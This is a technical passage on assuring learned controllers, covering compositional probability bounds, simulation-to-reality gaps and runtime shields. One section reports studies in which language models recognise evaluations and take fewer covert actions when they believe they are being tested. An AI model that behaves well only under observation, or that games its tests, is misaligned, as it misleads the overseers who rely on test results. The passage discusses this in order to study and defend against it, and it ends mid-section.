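These predictions rest on 300 runs per controller, which Neary and colleagues say give only rough estimates, partly because of sampling error. If a controller succeeds in all 300 runs, the test bound for a single component puts its success rate at 98.5% or higher, with 99% confidence. For five such controllers in a row, the lower bound on the system's success rate is 92.6%, with 95% confidence. That bound is below the target success rate of 95%. Showing with 99% confidence that a single controller succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 459 runs without a failure.

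The 2021 paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose, but that would be a poor choice for reliable controllers. With 300 runs and 99% confidence, it subtracts 8.8 percentage points from the observed success rate, whatever that rate is, so even if every run succeeds, the lower bound is only 91.2%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter near 100%.

A larger difficulty is that tests from random starting states measure the average success rate over the entry set, whereas the theorem requires the worst-case rate. Suppose the second controller always fails from one corner of the doorway, which makes up 3% of its entry set, and always succeeds from everywhere else. Tests from random starting states will measure a success rate of about 97%, which is the correct average. But if the first controller always leaves the robot in that corner, the robot never reaches the goal, although the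 model predicts a 95% success rate. More runs would not correct the prediction, because they would only estimate the same average more precisely.

There are several ways to deal with this:

- If the entry set is finite, as in the first labyrinth, the tester can test each entry state separately. Twenty entry states need at least twenty times as many runs.
- If the entry set is continuous, the tester needs either a limit on how quickly the success rate can change between neighbouring states, or a proof from the weights like the one for the race car of Ivanov and colleagues. The ball's entry set contains every position within half a metre of a point, combined with every speed up to half a metre per second.
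- If the first controller's exit states are nowhere more than K times as concentrated as the test's starting states, the second controller's failure rate is at most K times its tested average. With K = 10, an average of 3% could become 30%.
- The tester can run the second controller from the states that the first one actually produces. The result is valid for this pair of controllers, but it may not hold for another predecessor.

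The last option is the simplest, but it gives up much of the benefit of reuse. In the fourth labyrinth, controllers could follow different predecessors than in the earlier labyrinths, and so start from different parts of their entry sets. The close match between predicted and measured rates suggests that the corner problem did not arise in these experiments, but it is not much evidence about other tasks.

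### Components that run at the same time

A camera system and a braking controller both run throughout the journey, so there is no handover between them. Multiplying their success rates would require their failures to be independent, and a bend in the road could easily cause trouble for both. But there is a simple alternative. If the first component meets its contract in at least a share p₁ of runs and the second in at least a share p₂, then

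P(both) = 1 − P(at least one fails) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities. If two components have success rates of 0.98 and 0.97, both succeed in at least 0.95 of runs, which is only slightly less than the product of the two rates, 0.9506. The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, and it requires only average success rates, provided both averages are taken over the same distribution of runs.

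Vin and colleagues build ScenicProver on this bound. For each contract, the tool keeps a lower bound p on the share of runs that satisfy it, together with a confidence c that p is not too high. There are three kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates random runs and computes p with the Clopper–Pearson method.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof that every run satisfies the contract. If the proof checker Lean 4 accepts it, p is 1. Otherwise p is 0.
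- **Assumptions.** The user enters p and c directly, for example from a supplier's datasheet.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, then their combination holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂. Refining a contract into a weaker one keeps the same bound and confidence, because every run that satisfies the original also satisfies the weaker one. The output of this process is an assurance case, a structured safety argument that traces each claim to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it.

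The union bound adds up the failure allowances of all components, so it requires many runs when tests are the only evidence. Suppose tests must show with 99% confidence that a system of ten components fails in at most 0.1% of runs. If the components share the allowances equally, tests must show with 99.9% confidence that each one fails in at most 0.01% of runs. That takes about 69,000 clean runs per component, whereas testing the whole system directly takes 4,603. Combining results therefore saves work only if proofs cover most of the components, if component tests take much less computing time than full simulations, or if old results remain usable after a change.

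ScenicProver has another way to combine results, the weak merge, for two contracts on one component that cover different conditions. The weak merge of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) assumes that A₁ or A₂ holds and guarantees that G₁ or G₂ holds. It is most useful when both guarantees are the same, since otherwise the merged contract promises only one of them. Let q be the probability that A₁ holds. If p₁ is the bound for runs in which it holds and p₂ the bound for the others, the merged bound is

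q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂.

This is a weighted average, so the failure allowances are not summed. If a proof covers the first contract, p₁ is 1 and only the other conditions need testing. The tool saves the most simulation when the starting scene already shows which contract applies. If a proof covers sunny weather, for example, the tool can count every sunny scene as a success without simulating it.

### The emergency-braking study

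Vin and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated car that must stay more than 5 m behind the vehicle in front. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings. The radar's supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the vehicle in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's supplier guarantees the same when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The argument would therefore still hold if the camera used a learned system that nobody can inspect.

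These favourable conditions make up about 35% of the space of scenarios. A proof covered this part, and all the testing time went to the remaining 65%. A comparison analysis tested the perception system across the whole space, without using the supplier guarantees. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation. The table gives both results, reconstructed from the published assurance cases.

| | With supplier guarantees | Comparison |
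|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,643 | 3,594 |
| Simulated runs with a distance error above 0.1 m | 197 | 220 |
| Runs that the proof covers | 1,876 | 0 |
| Observed success rate of perception | 96.43% | 93.88% |
| Lower bound for perception, 99.9% confidence | 95.59% | 92.55% |
| Assumed bound for the brakes, 99.9% confidence | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| System bound, 99.8% confidence | 94.59% | 91.55% |

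The last row is the sum of the two bounds above it minus 1, and its confidence is 0.999 × 0.999. The controller does not lower the combined bound because Lean 4 accepted a proof of its contract, and the speedometer does not because the researchers assumed it was exact. They also proved by hand that the component contracts together imply the required distance, because the contract program Pacti could not handle the nonlinear arithmetic involved. With the supplier guarantees, the bound reached 93.27% after 15 minutes, more than the comparison achieved in eight hours.

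The study used simple stand-ins for all three sensors and a conventional controller with a proved safety filter, so it provides little evidence about real cars or learned controllers. About a third of the scenarios also relied on guarantees from hypothetical suppliers. If each guarantee held in only 99% of the runs it covers, the system bound would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

The published counts also contain a discrepancy. Both analyses estimate how often the same perception system is accurate in the same scenario. If the supplier guarantees held in the simulator, the two success rates should agree apart from sampling error, and the proof would only make the estimate more precise. However, the rates of 96.43% and 93.88% differ by about five standard errors. The failure rate over all conditions was 6.1%, when it should have been about a third lower than the 5.4% in the unfavourable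 conditions alone. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two campaigns drew different mixes of conditions. If the sensors violated the guarantees, the 94.59% bound would not be valid for the simulated car, even though it follows from its assumptions.

The comparison that Vin and colleagues describe as testing the system as a monolith also combines a perception bound with the assumed brake bound. Every run with a distance error above 0.1 m counts as a failure, even if the car stayed far enough away. In a direct test of the whole system, only runs in which the car came too close would count as failures. If none of the 3,594 runs had ended that way, it would have given a bound of about 99.8% in the simulator, at the same confidence. The study therefore doesn't show that the compositional analysis is better than a direct test.

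### When the stub differs from the assembled system

The union bound requires both percentages to refer to the same distribution of runs. Testing a component in its own stub gives a percentage for the stub's distribution, which may be different. In the earlier 28 m threshold example, changing only the distribution of sensor errors multiplied the failure rate by about 20.

It is possible to calculate how far off the stub's percentage can be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Suppose that, after any history of readings and commands, the stub's distribution for the next reading is within η of the assembled system's distribution. Then over a run of H steps

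P_system(failure) ≤ P_stub(failure) + Hη.

To see why, suppose we run the controller in the stub and in the assembled system side by side. If two distributions are within η of each other, we can draw a value from each so that the two values are equal with probability at least 1 − η. The two readings at the first step therefore differ with probability at most η. As long as the readings are equal, both copies of the controller have the same history and send the same command, so the argument applies again at the next step. The probability that the two runs ever differ is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ, and so at most Hη. If they never differ, the controller violates its contract in both runs or in neither.

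For example, suppose tests in the stub show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, η is 0.0001 and a run has 200 steps. The bound for the assembled system is then

0.001 + 200 × 0.0001 = 0.021,

or 2.1%. At ten steps per second, this run lasts only 20 seconds, but the possible mismatch already accounts for 20 times as much of the bound as the tested failures do.

The loss can be this large. If the real sensor has a 0.0001 probability at each step of producing a glitch that the stub never produces, and the controller always fails on that glitch, about 2% of runs will fail for this reason. To keep the extra term down to 0.1%, η would have to be 0.000005. Ruling out just one particular glitch at that rate with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 readings without it, and η covers every possible difference after every possible history.

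The bound can be far too pessimistic when differences are harmless. Suppose the sensor error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the stub's readings are all 1 mm too high. Then η is about 0.0008, and 200 steps add 16 percentage points to the failure bound, although 1 mm hardly matters when braking. If we instead measure the difference by relative entropy, which also adds up over the steps, and convert the total into a probability with Pinsker's inequality, the increase is only 1.4 percentage points. However, relative entropy is infinite if the real system can produce a reading that the stub cannot, so it does not help with the glitch.

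The extra term disappears if someone proves that the controller satisfies its contract in every run of a sound stub, because such a proof does not depend on how likely each run is.

### One distribution for every contract

ScenicProver can apply the union bound without an extra correction term because it defines the probability of every contract over a single distribution 𝒯, the distribution of runs of the complete system in its simulated surroundings. The perception bound limits the share of these runs in which perception meets its contract, and the brake bound limits the share of the same runs in which the brakes meet theirs.

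A test result for one component depends on all the others. The controller affects how close the car gets to the vehicle in front, and so which distances the sensors have to measure. If the team replaces the controller, 𝒯 changes, and the old 95.59% for perception applies to a distribution the system no longer produces. Vin and colleagues list as an advantage of compositional analysis that only changed components need new tests or proofs. This seems right for proofs, since they cover every run, but it holds for tests only if the change does not affect the other components' inputs, and in a closed loop it usually does.

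Using results from outside the tool can reintroduce the extra term without anyone noticing. Vin and colleagues justify the assumed 99% for the brakes by suggesting that a separate test could establish it. A test track has its own distribution of speeds, temperatures and road surfaces, so a 99% measured there would first have to be corrected for the difference between that distribution and 𝒯.

The component result and the contract also have to use the same unit, either individual commands or whole runs. The brake contract requires every full-braking command in a run to slow the car by the stated amount. If 99% of individual commands do so in the separate test, and a run contains 20 of them with independent failures, only about 82% of runs satisfy the contract. For the union bound to guarantee that 99% of runs satisfy it, the brakes have to work for 99.95% of individual commands.

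### Dependent evidence

The union bound holds however component failures depend on each other, but the success rate it guarantees may be well below the true one. If fog blinds the camera and the laser in the same 2% of runs and they never fail otherwise, both work in 98% of runs, but the union bound guarantees only 96%. Assigning the fog to a separate contract, as in the weak merge, would raise the guarantee to 98%.

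The confidence c₁c₂ requires the test campaigns to be independent. ScenicProver assumes this, although Vin and colleagues also point out that a single simulation can provide evidence for every contract on the components involved. Two bounds from the same runs are not independent, since an unlucky sample can distort both. Applying the union bound to the confidences as well gives a safe replacement, c₁ + c₂ − 1. For two results at 99.9%, this is 99.8%, practically the same as the product. The difference matters more at low confidence, and five results at 95% give 77% as a product but 75% by the safe formula.

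Checking several requirements in one run is usually worthwhile. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing* describes how to merge two tests into one. In its example, one test has a car change lanes behind another vehicle, and a second has it change lanes in front of one. The merged test checks both by having the car move into the gap between two vehicles. If every run that passes one test also passes the other, the merged test needs an extra condition that makes each situation occur separately at some point. Otherwise the tester could not tell which requirement the run had tested.

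None of these formulas accounts for an error shared by all the evidence. If every component test used a simulator whose tyres grip too well, all the bounds may be too optimistic. The 99.8% figure accounts only for chance in sampling the runs. An assurance case lists the simulator and assumptions behind each result, which makes shared sources of error visible, but someone still has to look for them.

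### What to recheck after retraining

A team that retrains its controller wants to keep as much of the old evidence as it can. The following table assumes that the contracts stay the same.

| Evidence | After retraining the controller |
|---|---|
| Proof that the controller meets its contract | Repeat it for the new weights |
| Tests of the controller | Repeat them with new random runs |
| Proof that the contracts imply the system property | Keep it |
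| Proof that another component meets its contract | Keep it |
| Tests of another component in runs of the whole system | Repeat them, or reuse the runs that the new controller would not change |
| Tests of another component in its own stub | Keep them, but estimate η again |
| A supplier's guarantee | Keep it if the component still operates within the supplier's conditions |

The method in the fifth row reuses old simulations and needs only black-box access. Suppose the team has stored 5,000 simulated runs of the old system, along with the random numbers used in each. It feeds the recorded observations to the new controller and compares its commands with the recorded ones. If every command in a run matches, the new system would have produced the same run, so the old result still counts. The team simulates the remaining runs again, using the new controller and the original random numbers.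 The 5,000 results are then the same as if the team had simulated every run again, so they form a random sample of the new system's runs.

Reusing stored runs works only if the simulator reproduces a run exactly from its random numbers and the team did not use those runs to train or select the new controller. The number of simulations saved depends on the kind of command the controller outputs. A controller that chooses among five advisories may well make the same choices in most runs after a small update, but a network that outputs a steering angle will differ in the last decimal place almost every time, so nearly every run needs a new simulation.

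When controllers run one after another, retraining one can make it necessary to retest the next. The retrained controller may still reach its exit set with the required probability but arrive at different states within it. If the next controller's bound holds from every entry state, no further testing is needed. If the bound is an average over random starting states, the new arrivals may be concentrated where the next controller fails, so the team has to test that controller again from the states it will now receive.

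## Whether results from a stub hold in the real environment

A controller's test results from a stub also hold on the road if the stub can produce every sensor reading that can occur there. Nobody can prove that a simulator imitating cameras, tyres and pedestrians meets this condition, but a tester can run the same tests in the simulator and on the road and count how often the verdicts differ.

### The same tests in simulation and on a track

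In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a digital twin of it (a simulated copy of a specific real place or machine).

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Tests differ only in the delay before the pedestrian sets off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. The car passes the test if its centre stays more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre.

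About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests failed. The researchers chose seven of the tests and repeated them on a track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with only passing tests nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. This is good evidence that simulation can find tests worth running on a track. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run another 10 to 15 minutes. Seven tests picked at random from the simulated ones would have had an 87% chance of including no failing test.

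There is weaker evidence that a car that passes a test in simulation is safe in reality. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the runs were drawn at random, but the researchers chose the tests deliberately. The distances also varied widely. In one test, the car stayed at least 4.8 m from the pedestrian in simulation, while its minimum distance in five track runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. In another, the minimum distance was 5.9 m in simulation and 1.9 m on the track.

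Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown. The researchers therefore re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two traces in position or timing. A trace that is 1 m off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1 from the original.

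The simulated paths were on average between 5 and 11 units from the real ones. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by 1.1 to 3.7 units. The simulator is deterministic, so the differences between repeats must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

With a bound on this distance, a guarantee from simulation could transfer to the track. Suppose the pedestrian moves identically in both, and the car's real and simulated positions never differ by more than d metres. The real car then comes at most d metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. With d = 5, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 m away to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. None of the seven tests met this requirement, as the largest minimum distance in simulation was 5.95 m. Fremont and colleagues likewise conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees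 about the real car.

### Many tests on a small car

*Mind the Gap!* reports a larger comparison with a cheaper vehicle, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car on an 11 m track. Three kinds of neural network steered the car and its digital twin from camera images. The researchers disturbed these images in 19 ways, such as adding fog, blur or noise, each at five strengths. The car and its twin each drove one lap for each of the 285 combinations of network, disturbance and strength.

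Each lap received a score from 0 to 15, based on whether and how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. The physical and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of combinations, while the physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

In the study, the simulated car drove a clean lap in 86 of the configurations that the researchers examined for test selection, but the physical car left the track in 25 of those 86 (29%). The 29% figure helps a tester decide whether to trust a pass in simulation.

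The gap was reversed for adversarial patterns, which are small image changes computed to mislead a network. Of the 36 configurations, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse for the physical car. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the patterns. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of disturbance.

On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed, possibly because of friction or the delay before the wheels respond. Comparing only the controller's outputs would not have revealed this difference. The physical car had no instrument for measuring its position, so the researchers estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width.

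The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the two cars ran different weights, and some of their disagreement may come from training. This is an important limitation if the study is used to measure the gap for one finished controller. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same driving software in both environments, though their comparison is far smaller.

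*Mind the Gap!* also tests a way to reduce the number of physical tests. The researchers ran the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and used the spread of the steering angles as a measure of uncertainty. Physically repeating only the clean simulated laps with above-median uncertainty would have avoided 44 of 86 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. The study reports the four missed failures as 5% of all the tests, but they are 16% of the failures. The method requires access to the network's neurons, so someone with only black-box access could not use it.

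### The same tests in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than building a track, and it shows how far a verdict depends on the choice of simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

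A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed. In each simulator, it produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as a failure if PeVi also did not detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran every scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios from | Failures | Also failures in the other simulator | Other scenarios | Also not failures in the other simulator |
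|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The verdicts agreed for 53% of the PreScan scenarios and 94% of the Pro-SiVIC ones. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. These differences came from how the simulators model movement, not from PeVi. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC after missing it in PreScan.

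An engineer looking for the cause of the failures would also have drawn different conclusions depending on the simulator. A rule-learning program linked the failures in PreScan mainly to car speeds above 68 km/h, and those in Pro-SiVIC mainly to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h.

About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages never reached PeVi, which may have contributed to the disagreement. The researchers repeated each scenario 20 times to compensate. Even with this flaw, large differences in such a plain scene give little reason to expect better agreement in busy traffic. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators.

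*Two is Better Than One* (2023) develops this recommendation for a lane-keeping system. The method generates roads in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures on which both agree. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator alone. The twin is also a simulation, so this result doesn't show how well the method predicts failures of a physical car. Agreement between the simulators also does little to reveal errors they share.

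### Adding the gap to a guarantee

Paired runs can become part of a guarantee if the tester draws the test cases at random. A case that fails on the real machine either fails in the stub too or passes there. Therefore

P(real failure) ≤ P(stub failure) + P(stub pass and real failure).

Simulations alone are enough to bound the first term. Bounding the second requires paired runs, one in the stub and one on the real machine. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a bound from the number of pairs in which the stub run passed and the real run failed.

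Suppose 4,603 simulations without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 0.1%, and 100 paired runs without a disagreement between the simulator and the real environment bound the disagreement rate at 4.5%, each with 99% confidence. The real failure rate is then at most 4.6%, with 98% confidence. Reducing the bound on disagreement to 0.1% would take 4,603 pairs. If none of the real runs in those pairs failed, they would bound the real failure rate at 0.1% without any simulator.

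Numerical scores seem to avoid this problem. Suppose that in 99 paired braking runs, the real car never stops more than 0.8 m beyond the point where the simulated car stopped. By the conformal argument for black-box tests, the probability that the real car overshoots by more than 0.8 m in the next pair is at most 1%, averaged over possible campaigns. The tester can then require the simulated car to stop at least 0.8 m before the obstacle in every run. If at most 0.1% of simulated runs fail this requirement, the real car hits the obstacle in at most about 1.1% of runs.

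However, if none of the 99 real runs ended in a crash, applying the same argument directly to those runs gives 1%, so the simulations have added nothing for this controller in these conditions.

The paired runs become useful when the team changes the controller. The 0.8 m comes from errors in the models of the tyres, brakes and sensors, and those models have not changed. If the new controller uses the brakes in a similar way, the team can keep the 0.8 m and repeat only the simulations. But a controller that pumps the brakes may expose an error in the tyre model that steady braking did not.

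The bound also covers only the conditions that the tester sampled. Suppose all 99 pairs were on dry roads, and 10% of real journeys are on ice. With no evidence about ice, the tester has to allow for a failure on every icy journey, so the bound for all journeys rises from 1.1% to about 11%. More dry runs cannot reduce it below 10%, so the tester has to measure the gap on ice, rule out ice in the controller's contract or find a physical argument that covers icy roads.

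For the same reason, the agreement rates from the experiments above cannot be used in the formula for another vehicle. Fremont and colleagues selected their tests by hand, and Borg and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios. Such tests are good for finding faults, but their agreement rates do not estimate agreement in ordinary driving.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

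The new UN regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. WP.29 also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to inform the US government's position.

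According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This seems sensible given the experiments above, since the tolerable gap depends on the system and the requirement, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document for the forum's November session that will cover test environments, among other topics.

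Rules already in force contain similar requirements. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems and took effect in September 2024, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, the sets of programs that make up a simulation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its criteria for judging a simulation are what it can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the intended operating conditions. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on applying the EU regulation and has an appendix on assessing toolchains.

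A supplier often has to develop a component before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down the requirements and environment it assumes, then develops the component against them. This amounts to an assume-guarantee contract, and the company that installs the component has to check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. If they do not, someone has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

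Writing the assumptions is the difficult part for a learned controller. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short guide to assuring robots, accepts tests on a simulator before integration but warns that assumptions about the environment are hard to specify and verify. Zheng and colleagues recommend that interface contracts state the required sensor quality, the maximum delay and the intended operating conditions. Specific assumptions like these make it easier to measure how the stub differs from the real environment. For example, an installer can check in a day whether a camera delivers its images within 0.1 seconds, but has no comparable test for whether "the simulator is realistic".

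### Controllers that can recognise a stub

So far the gap between the stub and the real environment has been an accident of modelling, but a controller can also respond to the gap itself. Suppose every trace from the stub contains some feature that real traces lack, and the controller keeps its contract only when that feature is present. It will pass every test in the stub, and running more of them will not show how it behaves in use. A controller with a hidden trigger fails on a few rare inputs, whereas this one can fail on every input in ordinary operation.

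This has happened with conventional software. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were accurate, but regulators had wrongly inferred emissions on the road from them.

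A proof over a sound stub would not have this weakness, because it covers every real history, whatever the controller recognises.

The problem is most pressing for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Such an agent is a controller whose observations are text and whose commands are tool calls. Its stub consists of imitation files, messages and users. The language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people test software, including AI systems, and a stub may differ from real work in many small ways.

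Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models detect these differences. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random sample of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

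A recognition score also gives a minimum for the total variation distance d between the two sets, the same measure of mismatch that appeared in the correction for stubs. No detector can flag tests more than d more often than it flags real use. This limits its score to

1 − (1 − d)²/2.

A score of 0.83 therefore requires d to be at least about 0.42. An agent that acted on this cue could show some behavior about 42 percentage points more often in real use than in tests, so a 1% failure rate in tests would guarantee almost nothing about the failure rate in real use.

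The figure applies to that particular collection, which included exam-style questions that are easy to recognise. A carefully built stub could have a much smaller d. The researchers also asked the models directly, and a model that answers correctly when asked may not consider the question during a task.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that the model remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure may differ from how often it recognised a test, because it may have done so without writing it down, or guessed wrongly. Both studies concern models from 2025, and more capable successors may well recognise tests more often.

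### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent can recognise a test and still behave as it usually does, just as a driver can drive normally while knowing that an examiner is in the car. If the agent keeps its contract for reasons unrelated to the test, recognising the test does not weaken the inference from its behaviour in the test to its behaviour in use.

An agent may behave differently in a stub if it believes it is being tested, but evaluators have to show that this is true of the agent they are studying. Comparing transcripts in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it does not gives only weak evidence, because the more artificial scenarios may also tempt the agent more strongly to misbehave. An experiment has to change whether the agent believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

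In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested and more when they were not. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests, so 0.4% is not a safe estimate of the rate in real use.

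Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more frequent. This method requires access to the model's internals. A tester without that access can only vary what the agent sees, for example by running one task in several versions that differ in how artificial they look. If the failure rate rises as the versions become more realistic, the tester has good reason to distrust the original result. If it stays constant, the evidence is reassuring but limited, because the agent may have recognised every version as a test.

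The other reply is that testers can make stubs more realistic. They can build tasks from records of real use, remove obvious signs of artificiality and check whether a separate model can still tell the stub from the real environment. This reduces the mismatch and also helps against ordinary modelling errors. But the agent being tested may notice cues that the separate model missed, and the tester has to repeat the check for every new model.

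Realism is hardest to achieve in the tests where it matters most. A convincing test of whether an agent would damage a company's computers needs a realistic simulated company, with years of files and colleagues who answer messages. The easiest way to make the simulation realistic is to connect it to real systems, but then the test itself can cause damage.

### Test environments that were not closed

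The soundness condition concerns the controller's inputs. A safe test also requires that every command the controller can send affects only the stub. A brake controller on a test bench usually meets this requirement because its output goes only to a simulator. For an agent that can send arbitrary requests over a network, the tester has to close every route out of the environment.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed evaluation incidents in which a test environment that people believed to be closed reached real systems. In this kind of fault, testers permit dangerous commands because they wrongly believe the commands can have no real effect. It is the converse of the problem with a recognisable stub, where a controller behaves well because it correctly identifies a test.

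Both conditions can fail in the same test. If the stub passes a request to a real system, that system also sends the reply, so the agent receives readings that the testers did not design, from a distribution they do not know. Any failure rate calculated for the intended stub then does not describe the actual runs.

A controller's belief about whether its environment is real can make results from a stub even less reliable. Suppose an agent would refuse to attack a real company's computers but is willing to attack simulated ones in an exercise. This is acceptable in a closed environment, but if the environment is connected to real systems, the same decision harms a real company, even though the agent did what the exercise asked. Training an agent to behave well only when it believes the consequences are real would therefore be unsafe, because its safety would depend on how accurately it distinguishes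 real systems from simulated ones.

Testers can treat closure as a contract of the test environment and check it before the controller runs. They can replace the controller with a simple program that tries every permitted kind of outgoing connection to a harmless address they own. If any attempt arrives, the environment is open. If none arrives, the test has ruled out only the routes the program tried, as with other black-box tests. A proof that the environment has no outgoing connection is stronger, and often feasible because the network configuration is conventional software that someone can read.

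## Monitoring and enforcing the contract during operation

If neither proof nor testing can establish a controller's guarantee in advance, engineers can check the contract at every step while the machine runs and intervene when the controller is about to break it. This approach requires only the values that cross the interface, so it also works for a controller whose internals nobody can inspect.

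### Monitors, shields and the Simplex architecture

An assumption monitor checks whether the controller's contract still covers its inputs. In the braking example, it raises an alarm if a distance estimate arrives late or is more than 6 m below or 4 m above the previous one. These limits follow from the contracts of the sensors and the car, so an alarm means that one of them has broken its contract. The run-time guards proposed for ACAS Xu similarly check whether an input lies in a region that a proof covers. Statistical results are harder to protect, because no single reading can show that the distribution of runs has changed.

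False alarms can make a machine useless. At ten steps per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm once every 10,000 steps does so about every 17 minutes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore judges a monitor by how much it reduces availability as well as how much it improves safety.

A guarantee monitor checks the outputs. In the braking example, it raises an alarm if the estimate is 29 m or less and the command is below full braking. If the monitor only observes, the faulty command reaches the brakes before the alarm is raised. A backup can then take over only at the next step, and this delay raises the safe threshold to 31 m.

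A shield avoids this delay because it sits between the controller and the plant and replaces a forbidden command before it takes effect. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* points out that one proved formula for the permitted commands can trigger a fallback controller, restrict the network's choices during training and operation, or serve as the property that a verifier checks in the network before operation.

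The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, uses a monitor to switch between two whole controllers, an unverified high-performance one and a simple safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while they were running. The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the high-performance one. Zheng and colleagues call this asymmetry fundamental because it lets the safe controller stay small enough to verify.

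### A filter for the braking controller

Suppose a learned network proposes a brake command at every step, and a short conventional program decides what to send to the brakes:

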